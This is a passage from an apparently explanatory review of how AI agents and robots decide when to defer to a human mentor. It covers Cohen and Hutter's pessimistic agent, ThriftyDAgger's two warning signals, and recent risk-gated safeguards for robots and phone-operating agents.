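Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, combine belief and harm in an agent that plans for the worst. The agent receives rewards between 0 and 1 and has a mentor, such as a human, who can choose actions on its behalf. Its hypotheses are world-models, which predict what the agent will observe and what reward it will get after each action. At each step, it does the following:

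1. It ranks the world-models by posterior probability and takes them from the top until their total exceeds a fraction $\beta$, such as 95%.
2. For every policy, it finds the lowest expected reward that any of these models predicts. It prefers the policy for which this worst case is best, and calls that value $Y$.
3. It picks one world-model and one model of the mentor at random, in proportion to their posterior probabilities, and calculates the expected reward $X$ if that mentor acted in that world.
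4. It draws a random positive number $Z$ and defers to the mentor if $X > Y + Z$. It also defers if $Y = 0$, which means that every policy has a worst case of zero.

The more reward a mentor might gain over the agent's cautious plan, the more often the agent asks. The fraction $\beta$ is the same for every decision, so the stakes affect the agent only through the rewards.

In the shared folder example, suppose each decision is a single step with a reward of 1 minus a thousandth of the loss. At $\beta = 0.95$, H1 and H2 together exceed the required fraction, so the agent ignores H3 and deletes the archive without asking. At $\beta = 0.98$, it has to include H3. The worst-case reward is then 0 for deleting the archive and 0.995 for keeping it, so the agent prefers to keep it. For the file names, it prefers renaming, which has a worst-case reward of 0.998.

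A mentor who knew what the user wanted would earn a reward of 1 in either case, a gain of 0.005 for the archive and 0.002 for the file names. One option Cohen and Hutter allow is for $Z$ to be equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 2. The agent then asks about the archive 0.25% of the time and about the file names 0.1% of the time. It asks more often when more is at stake, but with these figures it nearly always keeps the archive without asking.

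### Respecting precedent

Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually performs at least as well as its mentor, while its probability of asking approaches zero. Their main safety result is about events that have never happened. For any such event $E$ that is simple enough for the agent's models to detect, the probability that the agent never causes $E$ for the first time by its own action is at least

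$$1 - \frac{1-\beta}{c_E\, w(\mu)}$$

Here $w(\mu)$ is the prior probability of the true world-model. The term $c_E$ comes from comparing the true model with a copy that is identical except that the reward is zero forever once $E$ happens. Until then, the two models make the same predictions, so no evidence can change the ratio of their probabilities, which is $c_E$.

If $\beta$ is high enough, the gloomy copy is always among the models the agent considers. Any plan that would cause $E$ then has a worst case of zero. The agent chooses a plan with a better worst case or, if there is none, defers to the mentor. If the mentor would never cause a particular catastrophe, the agent probably won't either, even though nobody has told it what a catastrophe is.

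The required $\beta$ can be extreme. Suppose the true model has a prior of one in a million and the gloomy copy is a thousand times less probable. For a 99.9% guarantee, the agent may ignore at most $10^{-12}$ of its posterior. If an initial period under the mentor's control raised the true model's probability to 50%, the agent could ignore up to $5 \times 10^{-7}$.

The guarantee covers harmless novelties as well as disasters. A sufficiently pessimistic agent would leave the first use of a new file format to the mentor, just as it would leave the first deletion of a storage volume. However, the agent can still do better than the mentor without causing anything unprecedented. In one example, the mentor flips a coin to choose between two actions, one of which always earns twice as much reward as the other, and the agent learns to favour the better one.

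Cohen and Hutter's agent is a mathematical ideal. Its calculations are feasible only for very simple sets of models, and the set must include the true world-model. The results on performance and asking hold only in the long run, with no bound on how long that takes.

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) describes a later agent that averages over its world-models instead of taking the worst case. Its prior gives some probability to any new event bringing the lowest possible reward, $-L$, from then on. If $L$ is large enough, even a small probability of this lowers the expected value of the agent's best plan enough that control passes to a mentor. The agent defers for safety on at most a fixed number of steps, and the expected number of steps on which mentors explore grows roughly in proportion to $T^{2/3}$ over $T$ steps. This deferral rule is close to an expected-loss rule in which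 the designer chooses the stakes directly.

### Two warning signals in one robot

Experiments with combined rules are rare. *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) describes an early one, in which robots learned to imitate a human and to request help during training. The robot hands control to the human when five neural networks, trained on different samples of the human's demonstrations, disagree about what to do, or when a separate network estimates a low chance of completing the task. The thresholds adjust automatically so that each signal triggers a request in about 1% of situations.

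In the main test, a simulated robot arm had to pick up a ring and place it over a cylinder. Hoque and colleagues trained one version with both signals and two more with one signal each.

| When the robot asks | Successes without help | Successes with help | Human actions used in training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The networks disagree | 49 of 100 | 18 of 20 | 3,623 |
| Failure seems likely | 49 of 100 | 12 of 20 | 5,242 |
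| Either | 73 of 100 | 20 of 20 | 6,840 |

The signals detect different problems. Networks trained on the same demonstrations may agree about how to grip the ring in a familiar position, even if the robot often drops it there. Disagreement can reveal situations unlike any the robot has seen, where an estimate of failure is unreliable.

However, the version with both signals also got more teaching. All three versions started with the same 2,687 demonstrated actions. The human then added 4,153 when either signal could trigger a request, compared with 936 for disagreement alone and 2,555 for likely failure alone. Some of the improvement from 49 to 73 successes may therefore come from the extra data. The results with human help are also hard to compare, because each version had learned a different policy and the gap between 18 and 20 successes out of 20 is too small to show that one version did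 better.

A second task, stacking blocks, suggests that the amount of teaching doesn't fully explain the results. The robot succeeded 31 times out of 100 if it had asked for help during training only when there was disagreement, 8 times if it had asked only when failure seemed likely, and 52 times if it had used both rules. Asking only about likely failure led to much worse results than asking only about disagreement, even though it brought in more human actions.

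The study gives even less evidence about stakes. Hoque and colleagues use "risk" to mean the probability of failing, and they count every failure the same. A robot that used their rule would treat dropping a ring like dropping a glass of acid if both were equally likely. The experiment supports using two different signs that a mistake is coming, but it doesn't test whether a robot should ask more readily when a mistake would be worse.

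### Newer gates for robots and software agents

More recent robot studies have mostly tried to improve or replace the warning signal. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (2025) argues that a fixed uncertainty threshold adapts poorly as the robot learns, and trains the robot to predict when a human would step in. *Reward-DAgger* (2026) requests help based on a general-purpose model's estimates of the robot's progress. In simulation, the robot's success rate without help rose over three rounds of training, and the method gained more per unit of human effort than the alternatives.

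The choice of threshold may matter more than the choice of uncertainty measure. *Confidence-Gated Robot Autonomy* (2026) compared seven such measures on Ego4D, a collection of first-person videos. Swapping one common measure for another changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. Acting only on the most confident 10% of predictions reduced the error rate from 36.5% to 19.9%. This makes it more plausible that varying the threshold with the stakes would help, although the study didn't test that.

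*Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) also uses a fixed threshold for language-model agents. It suggests, as a possible extension, making an agent more cautious about actions that spend money and more lenient about reasoning steps it can revise.

*CORA* (2026) comes closer to weighing harm. It adds a safeguard to agents that operate phone apps. A model estimates the risk that each proposed action will be harmful, and the system keeps the rate of harmful actions within a set budget. The safeguard worked better when the model considered the proposed action as well as the screen, since the same screen can offer both "Cancel" and "Confirm Transfer." At the strictest fixed threshold, considering both reduced interventions from 19.5% of actions to 14.2%, and harmful actions stayed well below the 5% budget either way. But a small unwanted purchase still counts as much toward such a budget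 as an emptied bank account, unless the designer sets separate budgets.

An AI system that defers when risk passes a threshold may ask for help at the wrong time, even if its risk estimate is accurate. Lin and colleagues report the argument that such a rule works only if human intervention becomes more useful as risk rises. Once a robot has dropped a glass, failure is certain, but a human can no longer prevent it. The best time to ask may be earlier, when failure is less likely and the human can still change the outcome.

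DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju varied the stakes of an error separately from its probability, which none of the robot studies did, but they stated the stakes in the prompt. A fairer test of a combined rule could give the same robot fragile and sturdy objects that are equally hard to grip, allow every version the same number of human corrections, and count the value of what each version breaks.
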